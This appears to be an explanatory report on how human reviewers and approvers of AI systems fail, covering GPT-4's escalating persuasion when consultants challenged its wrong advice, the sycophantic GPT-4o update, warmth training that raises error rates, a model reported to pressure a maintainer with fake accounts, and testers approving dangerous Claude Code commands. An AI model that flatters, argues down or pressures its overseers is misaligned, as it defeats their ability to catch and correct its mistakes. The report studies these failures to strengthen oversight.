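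But this was a weak test of sympathy against argument. The emotional agents did not make people feel significantly more empathy for the cause, so the experiment couldn't show how more empathy would have affected donations. The rational agents had little room for evidence, because each message had to be under 50 words. In a separate check, most people did not recognize the pessimistic, rational agents as rational. With about 45 people per personality, the study could easily have missed small differences.

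People who felt closer to the agent did give more, by about €1 for each point on a seven-point scale of closeness. Trust and empathy for the cause also went with larger donations. Participants answered these questions after deciding what to give, so the correlations don't establish that rapport increased donations. Generous people may feel closer to anyone who asks for a donation, and someone who has just given money has a reason to think well of the person or program that asked for it.

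The results for attitude are another reason not to infer decisions from feelings. Participants considered the pessimistic agents less trustworthy and less competent than the optimistic ones, yet gave them slightly more (p = .05). *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that in this experiment and another on emotional language, changes in trust and empathy did not bring consistent changes in donations.

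## Consultants, raters and approvers who check AI systems at work

Participants in the flood-barrier experiment had nothing at stake. People who review AI systems at work may be experts, may have to answer for their mistakes and may use the same system every day. Studies of consultants, raters and approvers show some of the ways they go wrong, but none varied rapport and argument separately.

### A business problem that GPT-4 got wrong

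In 2023, Boston Consulting Group and a team of academics tested how GPT-4 affected the work of 758 of the firm's consultants. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports that about half of them worked on a problem designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without close guidance.

The consultants had to tell the chief executive of a fictional company which of its three clothing brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet of business data and notes from interviews with people at the company. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed the answer. Each consultant wrote a memo recommending one brand. Their performance could affect their bonus.

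| Group | People | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence of memo (1 to 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 129 | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to using it | 125 | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and made more mistakes. Those who also received videos and documents about using the tool did worst, although the gap between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance (p = .08).

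Graders who did not know the right answer scored each memo for coherence, judging only how clear, well supported and persuasive it was. After adjustment for other differences, wrong memos written with GPT-4 scored higher than correct memos written without it, at about 7 against about 6. A chief executive who chose the better-argued of two recommendations could easily have picked the wrong one.

### GPT-4's replies to challenges

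Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues later examined the conversations in which consultants had questioned GPT-4's advice. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes their analysis, which drew on a log of 4,339 prompts. The researchers sorted the tactics in GPT-4's replies into Aristotle's three kinds of appeal:

- **Credibility (ethos):** apologizing for errors while calling them minor, displaying calculations, or blaming the user for not supplying data.
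- **Logic (logos):** comparing data, citing precise-looking figures and reframing the analysis to support the original conclusion.
- **Emotion (pathos):** affirming what the user had said, mirroring their language and writing "we", as if the two were partners.

GPT-4 kept its original conclusion throughout, but its tactics typically escalated as a consultant questioned the advice. It first produced more statistics and other information in the advice's favor. If the consultant kept pushing, its replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort. After further questions, it used a wider mix of tactics, including claims of credibility, more arguments and attempts to deepen rapport.

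GPT-4 therefore tried argument first and added warmth later. This order doesn't show which worked better, and the categories overlap. Walsh lists apologies under credibility but also describes them as part of the emotional stage. A precise-looking figure can serve both as a reason and as a sign of expertise. The stream of figures also resembles the high information density that was associated with greater persuasion in the political trials.

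Some of the escalation may have occurred because many consultants asked for clarification or justification, and a request to justify an answer naturally produces more reasons for it. Downes (2026) argues that language models imitate how people respond when told to validate an answer. To show that challenges made GPT-4 more persuasive, the researchers would need to compare its replies to challenges with its replies to neutral follow-up questions.

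Downes also objects that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the business problem had a correct answer. The model's age is a good reason not to assume that current models behave the same way. The doubt about the answer is less convincing, because 84.5% of the consultants working without AI reached the answer the designers intended.

### 72 consultants or 244

Walsh puts the size of the study at 72 consultants, but Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts it at 244. The larger number matches the combined size of the two GPT-4 groups in the original experiment (119 and 125). The 72 appear to be the members of those groups who tried to validate the model's answers.

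The 4,339 prompts probably came from all 244 consultants, or about 18 prompts each in a task that took them an average of 28 minutes. If 72 people had written them, each would have sent about 60, or one every 28 seconds, while also reading the replies and writing a memo. AllMind's *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* also attributes nearly 5,000 interactions to the 244.

The evidence about escalation is weaker than the number of prompts suggests. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI persuasion bombing you*, a newsletter from a company that sells training in checking AI, reports 132 attempts at validation. That averages fewer than two for each of the 72 consultants, so few of them can have pushed GPT-4 through all the stages.

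### What the study measured

The published accounts describe what GPT-4 wrote but don't report how many consultants gave up a correct answer after challenging the model. Walsh quotes Randazzo as saying that a person may be persuaded, or "simply beaten down enough", to accept the output. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* says more cautiously that the flood of data "could" lead people to override their own judgment.

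The original experiment measured decisions, and access to GPT-4 led to more wrong ones. About 85 of the 244 consultants with access chose the wrong brand, whereas about 38 would have if they had been as accurate as the group without AI. But about 170 of the 244 apparently never challenged the model, so persuasive replies to challenges can't explain their mistakes.

Other accounts suggest that many consultants hardly checked GPT-4's work. BCG's analysts, quoted in Axios' *How AI can put mistakes into overdrive* (2023), wrote that even participants warned about wrong answers "did not challenge its output". Walsh's *3 ways to use AI* reports a further analysis in which 27% of the 244 consultants handed the task over to GPT-4 almost completely, 60% worked back and forth with it throughout, and 14% asked it only specific questions.

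The consultants who asked specific questions were the most accurate, though they chose this approach themselves and may have been better at the problem to begin with. If GPT-4's manner had been the main danger, handing over the task should have been fairly safe, and the people who talked to GPT-4 least should have done worst only if they happened to be less skilled. But handing over the task wasn't safe, because GPT-4's own answer was wrong. Some consultants may have been talked out of a correct answer, while others never worked one out.

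### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

Unlike consultants, who judge one answer at a time, raters can change how a model answers everyone. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users' approval contributed to this.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals. These can reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

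OpenAI's early assessment is that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has not published a test that removes only the new signal, so how much the feedback contributed is uncertain. Changes to how the model used memory and recent data may also have contributed.

A thumbs-up is a poor measure of whether an answer is right. A user may click it because the answer solved a problem, sounded kind or took their side in an argument, and the click doesn't record which. Someone who asked because they didn't know the answer may also be unable to spot a mistake. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

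Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, which generally looked good, and gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the launch checks included no evaluation for sycophancy, and the user tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just used to train the model.

OpenAI's expert testers, who had experience designing model behavior, spent a lot of time talking to each new model before launch. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy in this one, but some disliked the change in tone and said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

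The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The users and OpenAI's decision-makers made different mistakes. Users probably rewarded agreeable answers, which fits the claim that warmth influences reviewers. The decision-makers approved a flawed model because they trusted favorable test results over the testers' impressions. Rapport doesn't explain their decision, and the testers who noticed a problem were those who had spent the most time with the model.

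### Preference for agreement

The GPT-4o update was one case with several possible causes, but other research also suggests that people reward sycophancy. In *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, Ferrazzi and Smith summarize work by Anthropic in which AI assistants systematically favored answers that matched a user's views over more truthful ones. People sometimes preferred these answers, so training on their preferences could make the problem worse.

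They also describe a newer Stanford study, published in *Science*, which tested 11 models on requests for advice about relationships and conflicts with other people. The models endorsed users' actions substantially more often than human advisers did, and users often preferred the more agreeable models. Eder and colleagues found that agreement can also increase trust.

These findings are about agreement, which is different from warmth, since a blunt assistant can still tell users they are right. Raters who prefer an agreeable answer may also think it is better argued, because it supports what they already believe. Their preference for sycophancy is thus poor evidence that rapport outweighs argument, though it does show that raters can prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

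The consequences also depend on the job. A person asking about a quarrel with a friend usually has a side and wants support, but someone paid to grade answers about medicine or tax law usually has no personal stake in the answers. Such a rater should have less reason to want reassurance, but may still favor answers that match their own mistaken beliefs.

### Warmth training and error rates

If raters reward warmth, developers who train on their ratings may also end up with less accurate models. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested how warmth training affects accuracy. They took 3,667 model responses from real conversations, had them rewritten more warmly with the same content, and used the new versions to train five models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

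The researchers gave the original and warm models questions with checkable answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the chance of an error by 7.4 percentage points on average, and this increase varied with what the user had added to the question.

| What the researchers varied | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
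| --- | --- |
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.2 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User states a false belief | 11.0 |
| User expresses emotion and states a false belief | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a larger increase of 10 to 30 points. That range presumably describes particular models or conditions, since the averages for the four tasks are all below 9.

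Several checks suggest that warmth caused the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, although the smallest scored 8.6 points lower on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but the average effect was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

In the most informative check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The retrained models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so training on rewritten conversations was not enough to cause the problem. Instructing the two models to be warm, without this training, also tended to raise errors, but the increase was smaller and less consistent.

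People who comfort someone often avoid contradicting them, so models trained on comforting replies may also have learned to avoid contradicting users. That would explain why errors increased most when users were sad or mistaken. Messages that expressed closeness to the model, the study's nearest equivalent to rapport, did not significantly widen the gap.

This study shows that a warm model may give reviewers more mistakes to catch. It can't show that warmth misleads reviewers, because no people rated or approved anything in it. But in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, a warmer tone made people agree more often with wrong answers, so reviewers of a warm model could face more mistakes and also be more likely to accept them.

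Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 150 are wrong, and a reviewer accepts 40% of the wrong ones, making 60 false approvals. If warmth training adds 7.4 percentage points to the error rate, the model gives 224 wrong answers and the reviewer accepts about 90. If the friendlier tone also makes the reviewer accept 50% of wrong answers, false approvals rise to 112. The acceptance rates are invented, but the example shows how moderate effects on the model and the reviewer can together nearly double false approvals.

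### Approval rates for coding agents

Approvers' decisions are the closest to those in the claim, because the agent acts as soon as they say yes. The best published figures are for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, it asks the user before running commands or changing files. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

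A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests.

Anthropic commissioned a test of how often people catch a dangerous request, with 1,053 paid professional testers as participants. They used Claude Code on a coding task and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through the session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", an automated check that blocks risky actions without asking the user.

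| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused only 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). If the testers would have approved harmless requests at the 97% rate at which real users approve requests, diagnosticity was 97 ÷ 86.4, or about 1.1, which is about as poor as for the students' judgments of spear-phishing emails. The estimate is rough because it combines two groups of people, and the 97% may include a few dangerous requests.

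Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the test when it made auto mode the default. It didn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked, so readers can't tell how well the automated check distinguishes harmful commands from harmless ones. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake could not destroy their own files, so developers working on their own code may be more careful.

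Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and the sessions came only from accounts that agreed to share their data. Users also weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves.

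### Habituation and automation bias

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring without consequences. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar problem, "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Tiredness can add to habituation, but well-rested people can also approve requests out of habit.

Automation bias is a tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other information or one's own judgment should count against it. It depends on believing the system is competent, not on liking it. The consultants who handed the brand problem to GPT-4 may be an example. The group given an introduction to the tool finished fastest and made the most mistakes, as one would expect if the introduction made them rely on it more.

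Rapport is unlikely to explain most of these approvals, because the testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session, when there had been little time for rapport to develop. After 50 or more requests, they approved about 95%. The increase fits habituation, but it could also fit growing trust in the agent.

The decline is less certain as evidence of habituation, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who saw it late may have differed from the others, for example by working faster or giving the agent more to do.

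Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. If users approved requests mainly because they liked the agent, they should be lenient about plans too. Plans are rarer and give users more to think about. Users may reject a plan only because they prefer another design, so the 39% doesn't show that people are good at spotting dangerous plans.

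Many users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. About 48% had a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests. People who approve commands before the agent proposes them can't be responding to how it asks, though they may be responding to its past performance.

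Approving requests without reading them can be a reasonable use of time. If, hypothetically, one request in 10,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to check properly, a user would spend almost 28 hours checking for every dangerous request they encountered. That is worthwhile only if the request would do serious damage. A user who rarely sees a dangerous request has little reason to keep checking, however they feel about the agent.

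None of this shows that approvers would resist an agent that tried to influence them. The permission requests in Anthropic's test were routine, and the testers had no long history with the agent. In a 2026 report, the UK AI Security Institute described a model that used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer.

An experiment could test whether rapport, habituation or automation bias causes false approvals. Approvers would review the same commands from either a friendly or a curt agent over several weeks. Halfway through, some would switch to an unfamiliar agent that they knew to be equally reliable. If rapport is the cause, false approvals should fall after the switch. If habituation is the cause, they should stay high until the requests look different or become less frequent. If automation bias is the cause, they should fall after approvers see the agent make a serious mistake.

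## Selecting and training reviewers, and arranging their work

An employer can try to reduce false approvals by choosing reviewers who are hard to sway, training them, or changing how requests reach them. Most of the evidence on selection and training comes from simulated phishing at workplaces. Those tests measure whether people comply with a single message, usually from a stranger, so they reveal more about inattention than about rapport.

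### Predicting who will yield

Personality questionnaires are a poor basis for selecting reviewers. Of the 116 tests of recipients' characteristics that Sommestad and Karlzén collected, 73 gave insignificant or mixed results. People's ratings of their own security knowledge predicted fewer mistakes in five of eleven cases, more mistakes in one and neither in the other five. Even written scenarios, which resemble job interview exercises, predicted real behavior in only one of three tests. Half the studies had fewer than about 250 participants, so they may have missed some weak associations.

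Professional experience does not guarantee skill at detecting lies either. Sommestad and Karlzén cite research in which police officers and auditors did no better than novices.

Past behavior predicts somewhat more. In the university campaigns that Hydari and colleagues analyzed, employees who clicked on one simulated phishing email clicked on the next one 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not clicked. But if the university had used one email to choose reviewers and turned away the 12.5% who clicked, the click rate on the next email would have fallen only from about 10.6% to 9.3%. It would have turned away only about a quarter of those who went on to click, and four out of five people it turned away would not have clicked the next time.

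Reporting was much more consistent. Employees who reported one email as suspicious reported the next 42.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for those who hadn't reported one. A record of raising concerns may therefore be a better qualification than a record of not clicking, since someone who ignores an email hasn't necessarily recognized it as fake. But every email in these campaigns was fake, so the data can't show whether frequent reporters could tell fake emails from genuine ones.

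It is less clear how much repeat clicking comes from lasting differences between people. Hydari and colleagues conclude that most of it does, but this depends on the lower of their two main estimates, in which a click and the training page that followed it raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 percentage points. Their preferred estimate is 7.1 points. A simple model without their adjustments gives 11.6 points, so the adjustments remove 88% of the apparent effect under the lower estimate but only 39% under the preferred one. Selection is more useful if the lower estimate is right.

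Many people make a mistake if given enough opportunities. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,773 employees of a large company for 15 months, and 32% clicked on at least one of eight simulated phishing emails. In a later trial at a hospital system, described in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), more than 56% clicked at least once in eight months. Susceptibility therefore seems to be a risk that varies with the person and the email, more than a trait that a few people have.

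In the company study, employees who used one specialized program for repetitive tasks clicked more than those who rarely needed a computer. An approver who handles similar requests in one interface all day may be in a similar position, though Lain and colleagues did not establish why the groups differed.

### What a screening test could achieve

Suppose that 1,000 people apply to be reviewers and 20% of them are susceptible. A test correctly identifies 70% of the susceptible candidates (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 70% of the others (its specificity). It rejects 140 of the 200 susceptible candidates and 240 of the other 800. In total, 380 candidates (38%) are rejected, 63% of them by mistake. Of the 620 who pass, 60 are susceptible, so the test cuts the susceptible share from 20% to about 10%.

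Halving the share of susceptible reviewers may do little for review quality. If susceptible reviewers approve 40% of harmful requests and the others approve 20%, halving the susceptible share lowers the average false-approval rate only from 24% to about 22%. These figures are invented, but a real test could easily do worse. When a single simulated email at the university was used to predict who would click on the next one, its sensitivity was only about 24%, though its specificity was 89%.

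Screening also helps less when the weakness is common. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, 86% of the testers approved a dangerous command. If 86% of candidates were susceptible, the 70% test would reject 64% of them, and 72% of those who passed would still be susceptible.

A trial set of realistic requests, some of them harmful, should be more relevant than a questionnaire. It would let the employer measure approval rates for harmless and harmful requests separately, so a candidate couldn't do well by refusing everything. But the set would have to be long. With 20 harmful requests, a candidate who would approve 20% of such requests in the long run has about a one-in-five chance of approving two or fewer. A candidate with half that error rate would approve two on average.

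### Anti-phishing training

Training staff to spot phishing made little difference in a trial by Ho and colleagues at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. In 2023 the hospital system sent ten different simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees, whom it had randomly assigned to a control group or to one of four kinds of training. The training was a web page that appeared only when someone clicked. It was either static or interactive, and covered either phishing in general or the email the person had just fallen for. People in the control group who clicked saw an error message.

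Averaged over the ten emails, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's (about 12.1% against 13.8%). The failure rate depended far more on the email's content than on the training, as these five examples show.

| Subject of the email | Control group who clicked | Range across the four trained groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
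| Login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

The effect was small partly because few people received much training. In a typical campaign only about 10% of employees clicked, so the rest never saw the training page. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. The trial therefore shows what happens when an organization runs such a program, but not how much people would learn if they studied the material.

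People who had completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than those who had received interactive training without finishing it. With static training, each additional completed session was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. Employees chose whether to finish, so the interactive result may mean only that careful people are more willing to answer questions about phishing. Employees who had recently taken the hospital system's compulsory annual security course were not significantly less likely to click.

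Training backfired in the company study by Lain and colleagues. The company randomly chose half of the participants to see a training page after taking a dangerous action, such as submitting a password or enabling macros in an attachment. Over the 15 months, this half took 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155 for the other half. The page may have given people a false sense of security. Of the survey respondents who remembered it, 43% said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% thought the company was protecting them from bad emails. The training was voluntary, so a compulsory version might have worked better.

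Earlier field experiments were more favorable to training. When Sommestad and Karlzén pooled 11 comparisons, training appeared to cut the risk of falling for phishing by 60%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 90% reduction to a 30% increase. Only eight of the 48 papers in their meta-analysis clearly described a control group. Without one, researchers can credit training when fewer staff fall for an email that was simply less convincing.

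An alternative is to give extra training to the people who fail most often. Ho and colleagues describe a study by Gordon and colleagues in which people who had failed at least five phishing tests had to take an intensive course. They still clicked more often than other employees afterward, though the course may have helped somewhat.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later study by Lain's team, supports earlier findings that susceptibility has more to do with inattention than with lack of knowledge. Ho and colleagues report that people in that study who received training did no better than people who received only emails warning of consequences for future failures. Most of the benefit of training therefore probably comes from the reminder it provides.

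Reviewers should get more out of training than these employees did, because checking is their job and an employer can give them time for it. But a short lesson after each mistake is unlikely to help much, especially if reviewers can close it immediately.

### Showing people that they can be fooled

People may ignore training because they think it is meant for someone more gullible. Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, tested a way to overcome this in three experiments on advertising. They taught people to distinguish advertisements that cited a genuine expert from those that relied on a false authority. The lesson made the deceptive advertisements less persuasive and the legitimate ones more persuasive, so it did more than make people suspicious of all advertisements. In the second experiment, the effect lasted beyond the laboratory session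 and extended to new advertisements.

In the third experiment, the researchers also showed people that a deceptive advertisement had fooled them. This produced the strongest resistance, though the lesson had some effect on its own. The researchers measured how persuasive people found advertisements, which is much closer to belief than to approval.

Simulated phishing applies the same idea, because people who click learn at once that the email fooled them. But this had little effect at the hospital and may have done harm at the company. One likely reason is that many employees closed the page within seconds, whereas Sagarin's participants had to pay attention to the lesson. The company's page also made some people feel reassured rather than vulnerable.

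Hydari and colleagues found some evidence that the design of the page matters. When the page had none of the features they examined, a click raised the chance of clicking next time by 6.2 percentage points. The increase was 1.3 points when the page appealed to emotion or taught a rule of thumb, and 0.1 points when it also urged people to report suspicious emails. But the study covered only 17 campaigns, each with its own email and page, so the apparent effect of a page could come from the email or the timing.

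Falling for one email also made people more likely to fall for the next, especially if it was similar. A click raised the chance of clicking next time by 4.1 points when the two emails shared no persuasion cues, and by 11.1 points when the cues were identical. Trainers should therefore return to the kind of request that fooled a reviewer, rather than assume that the reviewer has learned from the mistake.

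A hospital in Norway tried using a message to make employees uncomfortable about the gap between their beliefs and their behavior before they received a phishing email. Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, report that 14 of 32 employees who had read the message clicked (44%), compared with 22 of 34 who had not (65%). The difference is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of about 45 points to an increase of 3. The planned test, which also included 753 employees who had not answered the survey, found no significant difference.

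None of this training concerned rapport. A lesson about false experts might not help a reviewer who has come to trust an agent over several months. Retraining the staff at Clinton did not end illicit relationships with prisoners.

### Warnings and other changes to the work

Warnings worked much better than training in the company study. The email program showed some employees a warning above the simulated phishing emails. Lain and colleagues recorded 2,994 dangerous actions by employees who saw no warning, 998 by those who saw a short one and 893 by those who saw one listing reasons for suspicion. The extra detail made no significant difference. These warnings marked emails that really were fake, so a system that also flagged many harmless requests would probably be less effective.

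A warning helps at the moment of decision, so it doesn't rely on people remembering a lesson. Employers can change other parts of a reviewer's work for the same reason. The table lists five such changes and their likely effects, inferred from research on other kinds of influence.

| Change | Effect on rapport | Effect on a flood of claims | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judging a written request without a conversation | Removes most opportunities to build it | Small, unless the request has a length limit | The reviewer can't ask follow-up questions |
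| Fixing the criteria beforehand | Leaves less room for favoritism | Makes irrelevant claims easier to ignore | Reviewers may miss problems nobody expected |
| Adding a second reviewer with no contact with the agent | Protects the second decision | Small, if both reviewers read the same claims | More work and more needless refusals |
| Checking claims outside the chat | Indirect, by replacing trust with evidence | Large, if the reviewer checks the right claims | Time, access and expertise |
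| Rotating reviewers | Limits how long it can develop | None | Lost context |

### Written requests and fixed criteria

A reviewer who reads a request without talking to the agent has little chance to develop rapport with it. The agent also can't respond to each objection with a new appeal, as GPT-4 did when consultants challenged it. The reviewer should lose little by judging from a record if conversation is a poor way to detect deception, as the research on police officers and auditors suggests.

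A written request can still be warm, and in one experiment by Yazan's team, emojis and praise made people agree more often with wrong answers. A form with fixed fields would remove most of this warmth. An agent requesting permission to delete old backups would have to state which files it would delete, whether anyone could restore them and where the reviewer could confirm this. For chats, Walsh similarly recommends asking the model for neutral, academic answers instead of confident narrative ones.

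Arguments can still persuade people when the tone is neutral. In the flood-barrier experiment, the plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts more than the other assistants did. The form also needs a length limit, because AI models lost their lead over coached debaters once researchers limited the length and speed of their replies.

A short form may leave out the detail that would have changed the decision. For example, an experienced engineer might need to ask why the agent chose one folder rather than another. One compromise is to have the reviewer ask questions in writing and the agent answer in the same record, where a colleague can inspect the answers. Each answer gives the agent another chance to persuade the reviewer, so the number of rounds also needs a limit.

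Criteria fixed beforehand help with a different problem, the gradual escalation seen at Clinton. An engineer who decides on the first day that an agent may never delete files without a tested backup can apply the same standard months later. Fixed criteria also help when a reviewer faces many claims, because twelve reasons to delete a folder don't matter if it has no tested backup.

Fixed criteria can also miss a serious problem, as OpenAI's launch checks did with the GPT-4o update, so reviewers need a way to stop a request that meets every criterion but worries them. This brings back some personal judgment, so it is safer to let reviewers use it only to refuse or delay a request, not to approve one that fails the criteria.

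### A second reviewer

A second reviewer who has never dealt with the agent has no rapport with it. The hypothetical reviewer described earlier approves 97% of 950 harmless requests and 10 of 50 harmful ones once the agent becomes friendlier. Suppose a second reviewer checks everything the first approves, passing 95% of the harmless requests and 10% of the harmful ones. If the two make their mistakes independently, only 1 harmful action gets through.

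Adding a second reviewer requires about 930 extra reviews and raises needless refusals from about 29 to 75. That may be worthwhile for deleting a database, but not for editing a paragraph. An employer could limit both increases by sending only irreversible actions to a second reviewer.

Two checks often miss the same things. In Anthropic's test, people refused 14.6% of the dangerous commands that the automated check blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed (6 of 116). Adding the human decisions to the automated ones would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943, out of 1,053. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognize as dangerous.

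Two reviewers who read the same misleading explanation could make the same mistake, so the second reviewer should look at the proposed action and the underlying files before reading the agent's case for it. The second reviewer should also decide before learning what the first one thought. Otherwise they may trust a colleague's judgment instead of checking for themselves, as Palmer may have done when he carried Mitchell's package of meat.

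A larger group can catch a problem even when most of its members miss it. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. One report is enough to start an investigation. But of 7,191 employee reports that weren't about simulated phishing, 3,531 concerned benign messages and 2,371 spam or unwanted newsletters.

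An automated filter handled most of these reports, so the company's staff had to handle about one and a half emails a day. Employees who heard back after correctly reporting a malicious email went on to report more. Employers could similarly thank reviewers for justified refusals, which otherwise bring only delay and complaints.

### Checking claims outside the chat

Conversation with a model is a poor way to check its claims, because the model supplies both the claim and its defense. Walsh therefore advises people to check facts outside the chat. A reviewer considering an agent's request could, for example, open the backup folder instead of asking the agent whether the backup exists.

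Checking every claim is rarely practical. At three minutes per claim, the 37 claims in a typical conversation from the 2026 persuasion experiments would take almost two hours. Checking a few at random is a quick way to judge how reliable the agent is. If 38% of its claims are false, as with GPT-4o when researchers told it to supply facts, three random checks will find at least one false claim about 76% of the time.

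Random checks are much worse at finding a single crucial falsehood. If only one of 37 claims is false, three random checks will find it 8% of the time. Reviewers should first identify the claims the decision depends on, then check those. Identifying them takes some expertise, and the agent's explanation may steer reviewers toward the wrong claims.

Giving reviewers the means to check is not enough, since the students judged spear-phishing links poorly even though they could check them. The approval form could require reviewers to record what they checked and what they found, although those who are short of time may fill it in without checking anything.

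Walsh also recommends "judge agents", AI systems that criticize the output of other AI systems. They can examine far more claims than a person can and don't get tired. But a judge built on a model similar to the agent's may make the same mistakes, and Walsh doesn't report a test of whether judges improve reviewers' decisions. Judges should be most useful when they run their own checks, such as comparing two sets of files, instead of only assessing the agent's explanation.

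### Rotating reviewers

Rotation limits how long a reviewer and an agent can work together. Auditors, too, may work for years with the managers whose accounts they check. In the United States, the partner who leads the audit of a public company must step aside after five years, but the audit firm can stay. US bank regulators also rotate the examiners who lead teams at large banks. These rules reflect a concern that familiarity reduces skepticism, but they aren't evidence that rotation improves decisions.

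The audit rule is a sensible compromise for reviewers too. Changing one team member at a time, rather than everyone at once, keeps people who know the system and its history. They can tell when an agent's behavior has changed, as some of OpenAI's expert testers could with GPT-4o.

New reviewers may also be easier to mislead. Terry Pelz, a former warden, believed this of new prison employees. New reviewers don't know which requests are unusual, and may depend on the agent to explain its own past work. A written log of earlier refusals and the reasons for them would give them a source other than the agent.

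How often to rotate reviewers depends on how quickly rapport develops and how long a new reviewer takes to learn the job. A model earned considerable trust within a week in the romance-scam trial, so a five-year limit like the auditors' could be far too long. But rotating every week would prevent reviewers from learning much about the system. Rotation also doesn't address false claims, and a new reviewer may soon approve routine requests out of habit.

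### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include many systems used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, as well as AI used as a safety component in some regulated products. An ordinary coding agent would not usually count as high-risk, so the requirement doesn't cover most of the approvers described here.

Under the Act's Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page says that the overseers must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

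- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- intervene or stop it safely.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the employer or other organization that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them, which would help a second reviewer judge a written record.

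The Act requires a second human check only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. An organization using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Article 14 doesn't specify whether the second person may know the first one's decision.

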